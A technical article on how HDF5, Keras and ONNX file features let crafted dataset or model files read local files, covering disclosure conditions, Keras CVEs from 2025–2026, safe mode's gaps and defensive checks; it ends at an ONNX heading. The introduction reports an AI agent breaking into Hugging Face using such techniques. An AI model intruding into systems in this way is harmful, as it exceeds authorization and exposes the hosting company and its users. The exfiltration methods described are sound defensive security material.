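# Unsafe file-access features in machine learning dataset and model formats

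## How can a data file make a program open another file?

Machine learning uses two kinds of large file. A dataset file holds the examples used to train or test a model, such as images, measurements or rows of text. A model file holds the trained model, which consists mostly of weights, the numbers set during training. People publish both kinds on public sites, where others download them or view them on preview pages.

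In several widely used formats, a data file can hold a description of the data and the name of another file that stores the data, although most users think of a data file as self-contained. A program that opens the first file then opens the second. Someone can therefore create a data file that names a file on a computer they cannot access, and wait for a program on that computer to open both. If the contents of the named file are sent back to that person, this is called a local file disclosure. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts public models and datasets, and Heber (2026) lists this technique among the first the agent used.

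### Files, readers and external references

HDF5 is a format for scientific data that dates from 1998. Each HDF5 dataset consists of a header and an array of data, according to *HDF5 Datasets* by The HDF Group, the nonprofit that maintains the format. The header records the dataset's name, its dimensions, the type of number it holds and how the array is stored. A program needs this information to interpret the bytes, because the values 99, 97 and 116 might be the brightness of three pixels or the letters of the word "cat".

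A reader is the library or program that opens a dataset or model file and turns it into usable data. It reads the header first, then finds the data bytes and interprets them as the header specifies. These bytes are usually later in the same file, but an entry called an external reference can name another file or address from which the reader should take some of the data.

Formats added external references for good reasons. Synchrotrons, the ring-shaped accelerators that produce intense X-rays for imaging, can generate terabytes of data a day, and their hardware may spread a single image over several HDF5 files. With references, a scientist can open the whole image as one array without knowing where each piece is stored. Climatologists can use references to follow one location through a long series of files, each covering a different time, without first copying the data into a new file. The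 HDF Group's *Virtual Dataset (VDS) Documentation* gives both cases as reasons for adding one such feature.

ONNX, a format for moving models between machine learning tools, uses an encoding called protobuf, which limits each file to 2 GB, according to ONNX Runtime's *Working with Large Models*. Larger models usually keep their weights in separate files. According to ONNX's *External Data*, the model file gives the location of the file that holds each block of weights and, optionally, the byte where the block begins and its length.

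The designers of these features assumed cooperative users. The HDF Group's guide to datasets warns that every external file must exist before a program reads the data, but calls this "normally not a problem" because the application or another library manages those files. It advises care only when someone moves the HDF5 file from its original setting, since the external files may be missing from the new one. When the HDF5 file comes from a stranger, the problem is instead that the named file does exist on the new machine and belongs to someone other than the sender.

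### Whose permission does the reader use?

On an ordinary operating system, every running program, or process, runs under a user account, and the system checks that account's permissions when the process asks to open a file. A library runs inside the process and uses the same account. If the process can read a file, so can the HDF5 code within it, as The HDF Group's *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability* points out. When a library follows an external reference to a file the process is allowed to open, the operating system grants the request as it would any other, because the request doesn't show that the path came from an untrusted file.

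Heber and Pourmal (2026), in *HDF5 Audit Report*, call such standing permissions ambient authority, meaning that the process already has them and no one decides separately about each file it opens.

A program that opens files named in a data file is like a print room operator at a company. The operator has keys to all the filing cabinets, because staff often want archive material bound into their reports. Suppose a visitor hands in a manuscript with a note on page four asking the operator to insert the contents of the second drawer of the personnel cabinet there. The operator follows the usual procedure, fetches the papers, binds them in and gives the visitor the finished booklet. The visitor didn't need to pick a lock, because the operator had the keys and opened the drawer the visitor chose.

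The software equivalent of the print-room operator is a confused deputy, a program that someone without its rights induces to use those rights on their behalf. The counter corresponds to the trust boundary, where data from someone without those rights enters the program. An upload crosses this boundary when a preview service opens it, and a download crosses it when a laptop user opens it. A file is untrusted if its author lacks the rights of the program that opens it. The author may be a careless colleague at another laboratory rather than an attacker.

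The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler there (a program that translates source code) that had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. It also wrote debugging output to any file its user named. When a user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, the compiler overwrote it. The billing data was destroyed rather than disclosed, but the structure is the same, because the compiler used its own permission to access a file that the user had chosen.

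Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, but had no way to specify which one applied to a given file. He rejected checking file names as a fix. Blocking writes to the billing file would leave other sensitive files in the directory exposed, while blocking writes to the whole directory would stop people who had a legitimate reason to write there. He preferred what he called capabilities, in which the user gives the program access to a particular file instead of a name, so choosing the file also grants permission to use it. Software that reads HDF5 and ONNX files takes a path as text, so its maintainers can only use the kind of check Hardy distrusted or refuse external references altogether.

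### Three conditions for disclosure

An external reference discloses a local file only if three things hold:

1. The outsider chooses the path.
2. The process can read that path.
3. The bytes come back to the outsider.

Removing any one of these conditions prevents the disclosure. If the file reader ignores external references, an outsider can't choose which file it opens. A process running under an account without access to secrets may still follow the reference, but it can't disclose them. Whether the outsider receives the file's contents depends less on the file reader than on who runs it and where the results go.

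Suppose a researcher downloads a dataset and opens it on a laptop, and one of the dataset's references names a text file in the researcher's home directory that contains the word "cat". The program reading the dataset has permission to open that file, so the dataset appears to contain the values 99, 97 and 116, which are the byte values of the three letters. The person who wrote the dataset learns nothing, because the bytes stay on the researcher's laptop.

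Suppose the stranger uploads the same file to a public preview service, which automatically opens each new dataset and shows its first rows to anyone who visits the page. The library follows the reference as before, but the stranger can now read 99, 97 and 116 on the page and turn them back into letters. The service's machine may also hold passwords or access keys for other systems, which are far more useful to an attacker than a researcher's notes. Heber describes a case like this at Hugging Face, where the dataset service returned the contents of local files through its public interface.

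Loading a model can leak a private file from the user's computer. Keras, a Python library for building neural networks, used to follow references to external files when it loaded weights. *CVE-2026-1669* (2026), an entry in GitLab's database of software flaws, describes how the bytes of a local file became part of the model, where someone could observe them by running the model or examining a copy that the user had saved again. A person who loaded a stranger's model, adjusted part of it and published the new version might therefore publish a private file along with it. Further training would obscure the bytes only where it changed the weights that held them. Keras's "safe mode" guards only against unsafe objects in a model file, so it did not cover the reading of weights.

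The laptop user is still much safer than the preview service, because the stranger has to wait for a second step that may never happen. However, opening a file at home is not harmless if the result will be shared.

### Four classes of flaw

Several different faults can let a stranger read secret data, and fixing one may not fix another. For this reason, Heber (2026) argues in *Safety, Security, and Privacy in HDF5* for distinguishing what happened from where the weakness lies. Four classes of fault cover the cases relevant here.

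Sometimes a reader follows a reference as designed. The file is valid and the reader has no bug. The fault is in letting an untrusted file use the feature in a process that can read secrets. The HDF Group puts the Hugging Face disclosure in this class and objects to a conference talk that called it a vulnerability in HDF5 parsing. The group has an interest in that conclusion, but the facts support it, because the files were valid and Hugging Face blocked the access by changing its own software, without an update to the HDF5 library.

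A path check that fails is a different matter, because here somebody did try to limit where references could lead. ONNX requires each location to be relative to the model's own directory and forbids components that lead upward. Those components are the usual means of path traversal, which is naming a file so that the path leads out of the directory to which someone meant to limit access. Links can defeat a check that examines only the text of a path. A symbolic link is a file system entry that points to another path, so an innocent name inside the permitted directory can lead to a file outside it. A hard link is a second name for the same stored file. It contains no path at all, and to most programs it looks like any ordinary file. (HDF5 also has "hard links" of its own, which are names for objects inside a single HDF5 file and have nothing to do with the file system's.)

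Even a sound check can't protect code that doesn't call it. OSV's *CVE-2026-9335* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes this problem in Keras versions up to 3.14.0. Keras had helper functions designed to reject links to other HDF5 files, but its weight-loading function and its file editor bypassed them.

A program can also be made to open another file if it evaluates configuration text as code. A dataset often comes with a small text file that lists its parts and tells a tool how to load them. Some tools treat this text as a template with slots to fill in, and some template engines carry out calculations inside the slots. Template injection is a flaw in which a program evaluates an outsider's text as a template, which can let the outsider run code. This is usually worse than a misused reference, because code running inside the process can open paths of the outsider's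 choice and, if the machine has a network connection, send the bytes out directly instead of relying on a preview page to display them. The Hugging Face intruder also used a flaw of this kind, in a template engine called Jinja2. Heber distinguishes it from the HDF5 technique, which ran no code.

The last class is a memory error in a parser, the part of a reader that works out the structure of the bytes. Rapid7, a security company, describes one in HDF5 versions before 2.3.0. Code that unpacked compressed data read through a block without checking where it ended. If a crafted file specified more data than the block contained, the reader continued into neighbouring memory and, in some circumstances, placed those bytes among the dataset's values. This can look like a disclosure through an external reference, since both put unexpected numbers in a dataset. But the file specifies no path, and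 the leaked bytes come from the memory of the process, not from a file on disk. The remedy would therefore be to update the library, since banning external references would not help. Heber and Pourmal found that such errors recurred in HDF5's history because code used sizes, counts and offsets from the file before checking them.

### How public records describe these flaws

A CVE record is a public entry that gives a software vulnerability an identifier, such as CVE-2026-1669, and normally describes the flaw and the affected versions. GitLab lists that flaw as affecting Keras versions from 3.0.0 up to but not including 3.12.1, and from 3.13.0 up to but not including 3.13.2. The CVE is assigned to Keras, although the feature involved is part of HDF5.

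A severity score is a number from 0 to 10, calculated with a standard formula from the answers to fixed questions, such as whether an attack works over a network, whether a user has to do something first, and how badly it damages confidentiality. CVE-2026-1669 has a score of 7.1, rated high, and CVE-2026-9335 has a score of 6.5, rated medium. Their ratings differ only because the impact on data integrity is assumed to be low for the first and none for the second; all the other answers are the same.

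Both scores are also based on the assumption that a user must take some action, such as loading the file. That is true for someone working on a laptop, but a preview service opens every upload automatically, so a library's published score can understate the danger to a service built on it. Heber and Pourmal rate each situation separately rather than converting these scores. They rate the dataset service that returned local files as critical and the Keras weight-loading flaw as high.

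## Which HDF5 features point outside the file?

An HDF5 file is organized like a disk, with folders called groups that hold datasets and other groups. Each entry in a group is a link, which gives an object's name and location. According to The HDF Group's current format specification, a list of external files is an ordinary entry in a dataset's header, like the dataset's dimensions.

Four HDF5 features point outside the file. External raw storage reads a dataset's bytes from other files of any type. External links and virtual datasets refer to data in other HDF5 files. Filter plugins make the library load code that is already on the machine.

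### External raw storage

With external raw storage, the dataset's header holds a list of segments. Each segment has a file name, an offset (the byte where the data starts) and a size, according to The HDF Group's *Dataset Creation Properties*. The library joins the segments in order and treats the result as the dataset's bytes. The named files need no HDF5 structure, because the header already gives the number type and the dimensions. This feature can therefore return the bytes of any file that the process can read, including text files.

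Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 numbers of four bytes each, or 4,000 bytes in all, and its header lists two segments:

| File | Offset | Size in bytes | Elements, counting from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2,400 | 0 to 599 |
| B | 100 | 1,600 | 600 to 999 |

To read element 700, the library multiplies 700 by 4, which gives byte 2,800 of the dataset. File A supplies the first 2,400 bytes, so the element begins 400 bytes into the second segment. That segment starts at offset 100 of file B, so the library reads four bytes starting at offset 500.

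Suppose file B is a text file with the word "cats" at that position. Most computers store the lowest byte of a number first, so the four letters appear as the single number 1,937,006,947. Anyone who sees that number can turn it back into the word.

An older version of the library's source file *H5Defl.c* contains the loop that reads the segments. It reads the bytes it needs from one segment with an ordinary file read, closes that file and moves on to the next. If a file is shorter than its segment, the code fills the gap with zeros and continues. If file B were only 1,000 bytes long, elements 600 to 824 would come from the file and the last 175 elements would be zero. The format's 1998 specification, The HDF Group's *HDF5*, describes this behaviour as intended, because declaring a segment larger than its file leaves room for the dataset to grow. The zero-filling also means that someone who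 names a file on another person's machine doesn't need to know its length.

The segments can also come from one file in any order. A tutorial by The HDF Group builds a dataset from 1,000 bytes at offset 3,000 of a file, then 2,500 bytes at offset 0, then 1,500 bytes at offset 4,500.

The library opens the external files only when a program reads or writes the dataset's values, not when it lists the dataset's name and dimensions. Writing puts new values into the named files, and The HDF Group notes that the library creates any that don't exist. A program that opens a stranger's file with permission to change it could therefore damage other files as well as expose their contents.

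This is the oldest of the four features. Matzke (1998) wrote a test for it dated March 3 of that year, and HDF5 1.0.0 followed in November. The 1998 specification stores file names as web-style addresses with an optional protocol, host and port, so the design at least allowed for data on another computer. Only the file name is required, and without a host it refers to the local machine.

The feature is useful when an instrument writes plain binary files. A laboratory can describe those files in an HDF5 header without copying them, and older programs can still read the originals.

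### External links and virtual datasets

An external link is a group entry that stores the name of another HDF5 file and the path of an object in that file. According to The HDF Group's *Links (H5L)*, the feature dates from version 1.8.0, and neither the file nor the object has to exist when someone creates the link. A project can therefore publish a small index file first and add the large files later.

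When a program asks for the object behind the link, the library opens the target file and returns that object. It may be a single dataset or a group with everything beneath it, including attributes. Ordinary code that looks up an object by name gets no sign that the object came from another file.

By default, the library opens the target with the same access as the first file, so a program that opened the first file for writing can also change the target. The HDF Group's *Link Access Properties* describes a setting that forces read-only access. It also describes a callback, a function supplied by the program that the library runs immediately before opening the target. The callback receives the target's name and can prevent the library from opening it by returning an error. External raw storage has no equivalent callback among its access settings.

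A virtual dataset is an array assembled from parts of other datasets. Its header stores mappings, each connecting a region of the array to a region of a named dataset, usually in another HDF5 file. The HDF Group's *Introduction to the Virtual Dataset* gives an example with three files that each hold six numbers. The virtual dataset has four rows of six, and the first three rows come from the three files. The fourth row has no source, so it contains the fill value, a default set to -1 in this example.

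HDF5 also returns the fill value, without an error, when a source file is missing. This is useful when an experiment's files arrive one at a time, but it can also hide a reference to an outside file. A dataset that shows only the fill value, such as -1, on a laptop might show real data on a server where the source file exists.

HDF5 1.10.0 introduced virtual datasets in 2016. They can cover a growing series of files, because one mapping can specify a numbered filename pattern instead of a single filename.

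The library normally looks for a virtual dataset's source files when a program reads the values. If the dataset has unlimited size and uses a numbered pattern, its length depends on how many sources exist, so the library searches for them even when a program asks only for the dataset's size, as The HDF Group's *Dataset Access Properties* explains. A preview page that shows only dimensions may therefore open other files.

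External links and virtual datasets expose less than external raw storage does, because the target must be a valid HDF5 file. The library has to find an object inside it by name, which it can't do in a password file or a list of environment variables. An outsider could still obtain another user's unpublished measurements or model weights if those are in HDF5 files that the process can read. The outsider would have to know or guess the file's path and, for a virtual dataset, the name of a dataset inside it.

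An external link can also lead to an HDF5 file that contains a dataset with external raw storage. The library follows that second reference too when a program reads the dataset's values, so a program that inspects only the first file will miss the raw-storage reference.

### Filter plugins

A filter transforms data on its way to and from the disk, most often to compress it. HDF5 has some filters built in, and other people supply more as plugins, which are separate code libraries that HDF5 loads when needed.

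The dataset's header stores a filter's identification number (307 for bzip2 compression, for example), sometimes its name, and a few integers that control how it works. The header does not contain the filter's code or a path to it. When a program first reads data that needs the filter, HDF5 searches its plugin directories for a library with that number and loads it. According to The HDF Group, the reading program doesn't have to do anything special.

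A stranger who writes a dataset can therefore choose which installed plugin runs, and with what settings, but can't supply a new one. Usually the plugin just decompresses the data. But a plugin may have a bug, and a crafted dataset could trigger it on a machine whose owner had forgotten the plugin was there. Someone else might also be able to write to a directory that HDF5 searches for plugins. Heber and Pourmal list a case in TensorFlow 2.17.0, a machine learning library, which loaded HDF5 plugins from a location it did not control. A person with a limited account on the machine could use this to gain another user's rights. Heber and Pourmal rate the flaw's severity as high, but exploiting it requires access to the machine, which an uploaded dataset does not give by itself.

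The environment variable `HDF5_PLUGIN_PATH` (a named setting that a program receives from the system when it starts) replaces the default plugin directory, but setting it does not always work. Dichter (2022), in *Reading HDF5 with dynamic filters*, set it from within MATLAB, a numerical computing program, and then tried to read a compressed file. The error showed that the library had looked in `/usr/local/hdf5/lib/plugin` instead of the directory Dichter had chosen.

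Programs that don't need plugins can turn them off with `H5PLset_loading_state`, a function available since HDF5 1.8.15 and described in the HDF Group's *Dynamically-loaded Plugins (H5PL)*. They can then no longer read datasets that rely on a plugin, but can still read those that use built-in compression.

### Does a path prefix confine the library?

The three features that name files accept both relative and absolute paths. An absolute path gives the full location and, on Unix, begins with a slash. A relative path is incomplete, so the library needs a directory to start from.

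By default, HDF5 resolves relative paths to external raw storage from the program's current working directory, which is usually where someone started the program. This may not be the directory that contains the HDF5 file, so the same dataset can return different values depending on where the program runs. A setting called the prefix changes the starting directory. It can be an absolute path, a path relative to the working directory, or a path that begins with `${ORIGIN}`, which stands for the HDF5 file's directory. The environment variable `HDF5_EXTFILE_PREFIX` overrides any prefix the program sets.

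External links and virtual datasets use a longer search. For a relative path, the library tries these locations in turn:

1. each prefix in an environment variable (`HDF5_EXT_PREFIX` for links, `HDF5_VDS_PREFIX` for virtual datasets);
2. the prefix that the program has set;
3. the directory of the file that contains the reference;
4. the path exactly as written.

The library stops searching at the first location where the file exists. For an absolute path, it first tries that exact path. If nothing is there, it removes the directories and searches for the bare file name, so `/tmp/A.h5` becomes `A.h5`.

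According to HDF5's documentation, setting a prefix doesn't confine external links or virtual datasets to one directory. The library tries an absolute path before it considers any prefix, and it searches other directories if it can't find a relative path under the prefix. Khandare's *What is HDF5 external storage file read?*, a guide from the security testing company SecureLayer7, nevertheless recommends restricting the prefix "so external paths cannot escape a safe directory".

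The prefix for external raw storage has no such fallback, but it doesn't confine relative paths either. A test in the HDF Group's suite puts an HDF5 file in a subdirectory and its external data one level up. It sets the prefix to `${ORIGIN}`, and the stored names begin with `../`. The library is supposed to find the data there, so leaving the prefix directory is expected behaviour.

The HDF Group's description of this prefix doesn't cover what happens when the stored name is an absolute path. A maintainer can test a particular version by setting the prefix to an empty directory, giving a dataset the absolute path of a harmless text file somewhere else, and checking whether reading the dataset returns the text. Even if the prefix blocked absolute paths, relative paths containing ".." would still reach files outside the directory.

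The HDF Group added the functions that set the prefix so that programs could find external files relative to the HDF5 file, which helps when someone moves a whole directory. It never meant the prefix as a security control. Khandare's other recommendations, to reject files that use external storage and to run the reader without access to sensitive files, are sounder because they work whatever the prefix is.

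### Finding references without following them

Heber (2026), in *When an HDF5 file points outside itself*, recommends that services which inspect files should identify such dependencies without accessing them. HDF5 makes this possible because the references are in the headers and links, separate from the data they lead to. In h5py, a widely used Python library for HDF5, the following calls show them:

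| Feature | h5py call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| External raw storage | `dataset.external` | `None`, or a list of file names, offsets and sizes |
| Virtual dataset | `dataset.is_virtual` | `True` or `False` |
| Sources of a virtual dataset | `dataset.virtual_sources()` | The file and dataset named in each mapping |
| External link | `group.get(name, getlink=True)` | An `ExternalLink` object with the file name and the path inside it |

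For the dataset in the earlier example, `dataset.external` would list file A with offset 0 and size 2,400, then file B with offset 100 and size 1,600. It returns the same list whether or not the two files exist.

The usual way to get an object in h5py, `group[name]`, follows an external link and opens the other file. A program should therefore retrieve the link first and open the object only if the link stays inside the file. It also has to go through the groups one level at a time, because if `results` is an external link, looking up `results/january` makes the library open the other file to find `january`. The program should check a dataset's `is_virtual` property before reading its shape, because of the search that unlimited virtual datasets can trigger.

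Filters need a separate check. A program can read each filter's ID number from the property list returned by h5py's `dataset.id.get_create_plist()` and compare it with a list of the filters it expects.

C programs can get the same information from functions such as `H5Pget_external` and `H5Lget_val`. On the command line, `h5dump -p` prints the mappings of a virtual dataset. It also follows the references to print the data, unless the user asks for headers only.

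All these checks require the library to parse an untrusted file, so they don't protect against memory errors in the parser. Heber and Pourmal list such an error in h5dump, in HDF5 1.14.1-2 and earlier, that a malicious file can trigger. An inspection tool therefore needs updates and limited permissions as much as the program that later reads the data.

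## Why did Keras need repeated fixes for the same file-reading flaw?

Keras stores model weights in HDF5 files, and until early 2026 it followed external references when loading those files. Its maintainers then added checks, but the first version missed virtual datasets. After they fixed that, two functions could still open weight files without running the checks. Each of these three gaps has its own CVE record. A fourth, from 2025, concerns a different part of Keras, where a setting in a model's configuration could name a local file.

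### How bytes from another file become weights

Keras saves a model as a zip archive with the extension `.keras`. Kovelamudi and Chollet's *Save, serialize, and export models* describes the three files inside it. `config.json` lists the model's layers (the stages of its calculation) and how they connect. `model.weights.h5`, an HDF5 file, holds the weights, arranged by layer. A small metadata file records details such as the Keras version. People can also share a `.weights.h5` file by itself, for use with a model the recipient already has. Keras still reads an older format that stores a whole model in one `.h5` file.

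Loading an archive takes four steps:

1. Keras reads `config.json` and creates each layer listed there. The layers have the right dimensions, but their weights are only starting values.
2. Keras opens `model.weights.h5` and finds the group that belongs to each layer.
3. Keras reads each dataset in the group as an array. If the dataset depends on an external reference, HDF5 opens the other file at this point and returns bytes from it.
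4. Keras copies the array into the layer.

The array contains no record of where its bytes came from. Its dimensions have to match the layer's. Someone who writes a whole archive can ensure this because they also choose the layers, but someone who supplies only a weights file has to fit it to a model the recipient already uses.

Getting the bytes out again can be simple. A dense layer, one of the most basic kinds, multiplies its inputs by one set of weights and adds a second set, called the bias. If every input is zero, the layer outputs the bias itself, including any file data loaded into it. GCVE's *GHSA-3M4Q-JMJ6-R34Q* (2026), a database copy of the advisory for the first flaw, describes this method. If the model runs behind a public service, anyone who can send it an input may be able to recover the data the same way.

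Suppose the bias comes from a text file that contains the word "cats". Keras normally stores a weight as a four-byte floating-point number, and those four letters give about 1.94 × 10³¹. Trained weights are rarely near that large, so a user might notice. But the characters "2026" give about 0.0000027, which could pass for an ordinary small weight, so looking for strange values won't reliably find leaked text.

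If the user saves the model again, the new file holds the bytes but no longer contains the external reference, so a scan for references won't find anything. To catch the reference, a user has to scan the model before loading it.

People may load the file for reasons other than finding a model to use. GCVE also lists weights attached to a bug report and weights contributed to an open-source project whose automated tests load them.

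### The three flaws of 2026

CVE-2026-1669 covers the original behaviour. According to the advisory, the reporter made three altered weights files and traced which files the system opened as Keras loaded them. One used external raw storage to name a system file, and that file's text appeared in the model's weights, which is enough to establish the flaw. The advisory reports the same result for an external link to a plain text file, but this is hard to believe because HDF5 can follow such a link only into another HDF5 file. The trace shows the library opening the text file and reading from it, which would happen even if the library then rejected the file.

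Keras 3.13.2 fixed the file-reading flaw by refusing external links and checking that groups and datasets were local, according to the release notes reproduced in NewReleases' *pypi Keras 3.13.2*. The maintainers also added the fix to 3.12.1 for people who had stayed on the 3.12 series.

Sources list different affected versions. NVD's *CVE-2026-1669 Detail* (2026), from the US government's vulnerability database, gives a single range from 3.0.0 through 3.13.1. That range includes 3.12.1, but NewReleases' *pypi keras 3.12.1* lists the same fix for that version, so GitLab's two separate ranges are correct. Keras 2 may also be affected, even though the listed range starts at 3.0.0, because the advisory also applies the flaw to TensorFlow 2 and the reporter first reproduced it on TensorFlow 2.12.0, which came out before Keras 3.

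The second flaw, CVE-2026-12480, came from an incomplete fix, which closed the reported route but left another route to the same result open. Keras now had a `_verify_dataset()` method, but neither it nor the code of a separate file editor checked the `is_virtual` property, according to the CVE Program's *Arbitrary HDF5 File Read via Virtual Dataset Bypass in keras-team/keras* (2026). A virtual dataset is reached through an ordinary link inside the weights file, so a check for external links accepts it. It also has no list of raw-storage segments, so h5py returns `None` for `dataset.external`. Its references to other files are in its mappings, which Keras did not examine.

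The first advisory may help to explain the omission, because a maintainer could have followed all its advice and still missed the second flaw. It recommended that Keras check for external storage and for links that point outside the file, but did not mention virtual datasets. It also recommended tests based on its own three examples, none of which was a virtual dataset.

The second flaw exposed less than the first, because virtual datasets can draw only on other HDF5 files.

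Keras 3.14.1 and 3.12.2 reject virtual datasets. NewReleases' *pypi keras 3.14.1* adds that the maintainers also applied all their HDF5 checks to the older `.h5` model format. This implies that earlier releases loaded `.h5` files without the full checks, so external raw storage may still have worked with those files after the first fix. NewReleases' *github keras-team/keras v3.12.2* reports that the maintainers also fixed how Keras delays loading h5py until it is needed, so that the checks would work correctly.

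The CVE record for the second flaw lists versions up to 3.13.2 as affected and 3.14.1 as a fixed version, so the status of 3.14.0 is unclear. OSV's *CVE-2026-12480* (2026) lists 3.14.0 as affected, and the release notes introduce the ban on virtual datasets only in 3.14.1. The last affected version was therefore 3.14.0, or 3.12.1 in the older series. *Business information leak In keras*, an entry in the security company Fluid Attacks' database, gives the fixed versions as 3.12.3 and 3.15.0. The release notes contradict this, as those versions fixed the third flaw.

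In the third flaw, CVE-2026-9335, parts of Keras bypassed the helper functions that reject external links. GCVE's *Improper Handling of HDF5 ExternalLinks in keras-team/keras* (2026) names these helpers as `safe_get_h5_group` and `safe_get_h5_dataset`. The helpers also rejected soft links, HDF5 entries that store the path of another object in the same file. That path may pass through an external link and so lead out of the file.

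Two parts of Keras bypassed the helpers. `keras.saving.load_weights` put weights from linked files into the user's model, a flaw close to the one in the first advisory, which was also about loading weights. `KerasFileEditor` copied datasets and attributes from linked files into its own memory. Keras' *Releases* introduces the editor, in version 3.6.0, as a way to inspect, compare, change and resave weights files. A cautious user might well have opened a suspicious file in it before loading the model, and the editor would have followed the links.

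The description of this flaw stops at version 3.14.0, but the same record lists affected versions up to the fixes in 3.12.3 and 3.15.0. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3633* (2026) includes 3.12.2 and 3.14.1 among the affected versions. The description may name the newest version the reporter had tested. When a record is inconsistent like this, it is safer to rely on the first fixed version.

| CVE record | References that Keras followed | Cause | Last affected | First fixed |
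|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-1669 | External raw storage, external links | Weight loading did not reject them | 3.12.0 and 3.13.1 | 3.12.1 and 3.13.2 |
| CVE-2026-12480 | Virtual datasets | The new check did not test for them | 3.12.1 and 3.14.0 | 3.12.2 and 3.14.1 |
| CVE-2026-9335 | External links | The file editor and `load_weights` bypassed the helpers | 3.12.2 and 3.14.1 | 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 |

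Users need Keras 3.12.3, or 3.15.0 or later, to have all three fixes. The 3.13 series received only the first, so anyone using 3.13.2 has to move to another series to get the other two.

Many Keras installations probably still have none of the fixes described here. Version 3.10.0 is older than all of them, and it had 26% of all Keras downloads in a three-month count from mid-2026, more than any other version, according to pepy.tech's download statistics page, *keras*. The count includes automated downloads, so it does not measure the share of users.

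### What safe mode covers

Keras loads models in "safe mode" unless the user turns it off, but the setting protects less than its name suggests. TensorFlow's *tf.keras.models.load_model* defines it as a choice about whether to "disallow unsafe lambda deserialization". Deserialization, the first of the four loading steps, means rebuilding objects from a saved description. A lambda layer does its calculation with a Python function that the model's author chooses. The model file can contain that function's code, so loading a lambda layer from a stranger could run whatever code the stranger put there. According to the security company JFrog, Keras 2.13 introduced safe mode to block such layers.

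External references in a weights file take effect only in the third step, when the layers already exist and Keras has only numbers left to read. Because numbers do not run as code, the setting meant to stop hostile code did not check them or where they came from.

Safe mode also failed to block some of the unsafe code it was meant to stop. The documentation limits it to the newer `.keras` format, and OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* describes how Keras loaded older `.h5` models without checking them for unsafe code, whatever options the user chose. A model's author could therefore avoid safe mode by using the older format.

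In CVE-2025-12058, rebuilding layers could disclose a file even without running code. The flaw involves `StringLookup`, a layer that turns words into numbers by looking them up in a list called the vocabulary. The layer's vocabulary setting can be the path of a file containing the list. NVD's *CVE-2025-12058 Detail* confirms that a model's author could put a local path there and Keras would read the file even in safe mode. According to Debian's *CVE-2025-12058*, the contents then became part of the model.

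If the named file had "cat" on its first line and "dog" on its second, both words would enter the vocabulary without going through HDF5. Someone with access to the loaded model could then request the vocabulary and get the words back as text, without decoding any weights.

The path could also be a web address. Keras opened vocabulary files with a TensorFlow function that can fetch remote files, as VulDB's *Keras up to 3.11.x get_vocabulary deserialization* explains. A model's author could therefore make the server that loaded the model send a request to an address the author couldn't reach directly, such as a page on a company's internal network. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery.

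Keras 3.12.0 fixed the flaw and changed how the layer saves its vocabulary. When a user had created the layer from a vocabulary file, earlier versions saved only the file's path. According to NewReleases, Keras now stores the whole vocabulary in the archive. Legitimate new models therefore no longer need to include a path, and Keras can refuse to read outside files without breaking those models. The change also helps recipients who don't have the original vocabulary file.

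The first HDF5 fix came with a similar change to safe mode. Even with safe mode on, a layer type called `TFSMLayer` could load a separate TensorFlow model from outside the archive while Keras rebuilt the layers. That model could contain calculations chosen by an attacker. Since versions 3.12.1 and 3.13.2, safe mode has blocked Keras from rebuilding this layer.

### Forbidding references or permitting plain datasets

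To prevent flaws like the three in 2026, Keras has to check for every kind of reference to another file in every function that opens an HDF5 file. CVE-2026-12480 occurred because the checks missed one kind of reference, and CVE-2026-9335 occurred because some functions lacked the checks. HDF5 has three features that refer to other files, and Keras can open an HDF5 file in at least four ways: through a `.keras` archive, a weights-only file, an older `.h5` model or the file editor. Tests therefore need to cover at least twelve combinations. The first advisory's three examples covered only a few of these because they all used `load_weights`.

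Tests help, but maintainers can also reduce the number of places where a mistake is possible. If one function opens every HDF5 file and returns only datasets it has checked, any new feature that reads these files gets the checks automatically. Keras's helpers were a step in this direction, but other code could still get objects directly from h5py, which follows links by default. A project's automated tests could search for such direct calls and reject any new ones.

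Keras checks files for a list of forbidden features: external links, external raw storage and, since the second fix, virtual datasets. Such a check is easy to add to existing software and leaves most files working, but it fails if the list is incomplete. Even a complete list can become outdated if a new version of HDF5 adds another way to refer to outside data.

The alternative is to permit only plain, self-contained datasets and reject everything else. For model weights, a reader could require all of the following:

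- Every link leading to the dataset is an HDF5 hard link, so the object is in the same file.
- The dataset uses one of HDF5's three ordinary storage layouts (compact, contiguous or chunked).
- Its list of external files is empty.
- Its number type and dimensions are those that the layer expects.
- Any filters are on a short approved list.

HDF5 treats "virtual" as a fourth layout, so the second requirement would have excluded virtual datasets even if the programmer had never heard of them. It would not have prevented the first flaw, because a dataset with external raw storage has the ordinary contiguous layout and differs only in having a list of external files. The third requirement is needed to exclude those datasets. Writing an allowlist still requires knowing the format well, but an overlooked feature then more often leads to a rejected file than to a leak.

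A permitting list also rejects some harmless files. A virtual dataset can draw all its data from the file that contains it, and h5py's *Virtual Datasets (VDS)* describes how the library marks such sources with a dot in place of a file name. Keras already refuses these datasets along with the dangerous ones. This has little effect on Keras users, because Keras writes its own weights as ordinary datasets, so the permitting list seems the better choice for those weights. A general reader for scientific data could not be so strict, since synchrotron users and climatologists rely on virtual datasets to combine their files.

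A self-contained dataset can also crash a program without disclosing anything. Snyk's *keras@3.12.4*, the security company's list of flaws in that version, describes a flaw of this kind in `safe_get_h5_dataset` itself. An HDF5 header can declare an enormous array while the file stores almost no data, because HDF5 fills the missing parts with a default value. An array of 100,000 rows and 100,000 columns of four-byte numbers needs 40 GB of memory. Keras allocated memory for the declared size, so even a small file could cause a crash.

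The maintainers added protection against oversized datasets to the file editor in 3.12.1 and 3.13.2, but the loader remained vulnerable until 3.15.0. Snyk lists no fix for the loader flaw in the 3.12 series as of 3.12.4. Keras could prevent the crash by comparing the dataset's declared size with the layer's before allocating memory.

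## Why did ONNX's path checks keep failing?

An ONNX model larger than 2 GB has to keep its weights in separate files, so an ONNX reader must open some of the files that a model names and refuse others. Keras can refuse references to other files because its own models don't need them. The maintainers of ONNX's own library patched its path check in 2022 and again in 2024, and each time someone found a way past it. Version 1.21.0 fixed another group of these flaws in 2026.

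### How a model refers to its weights

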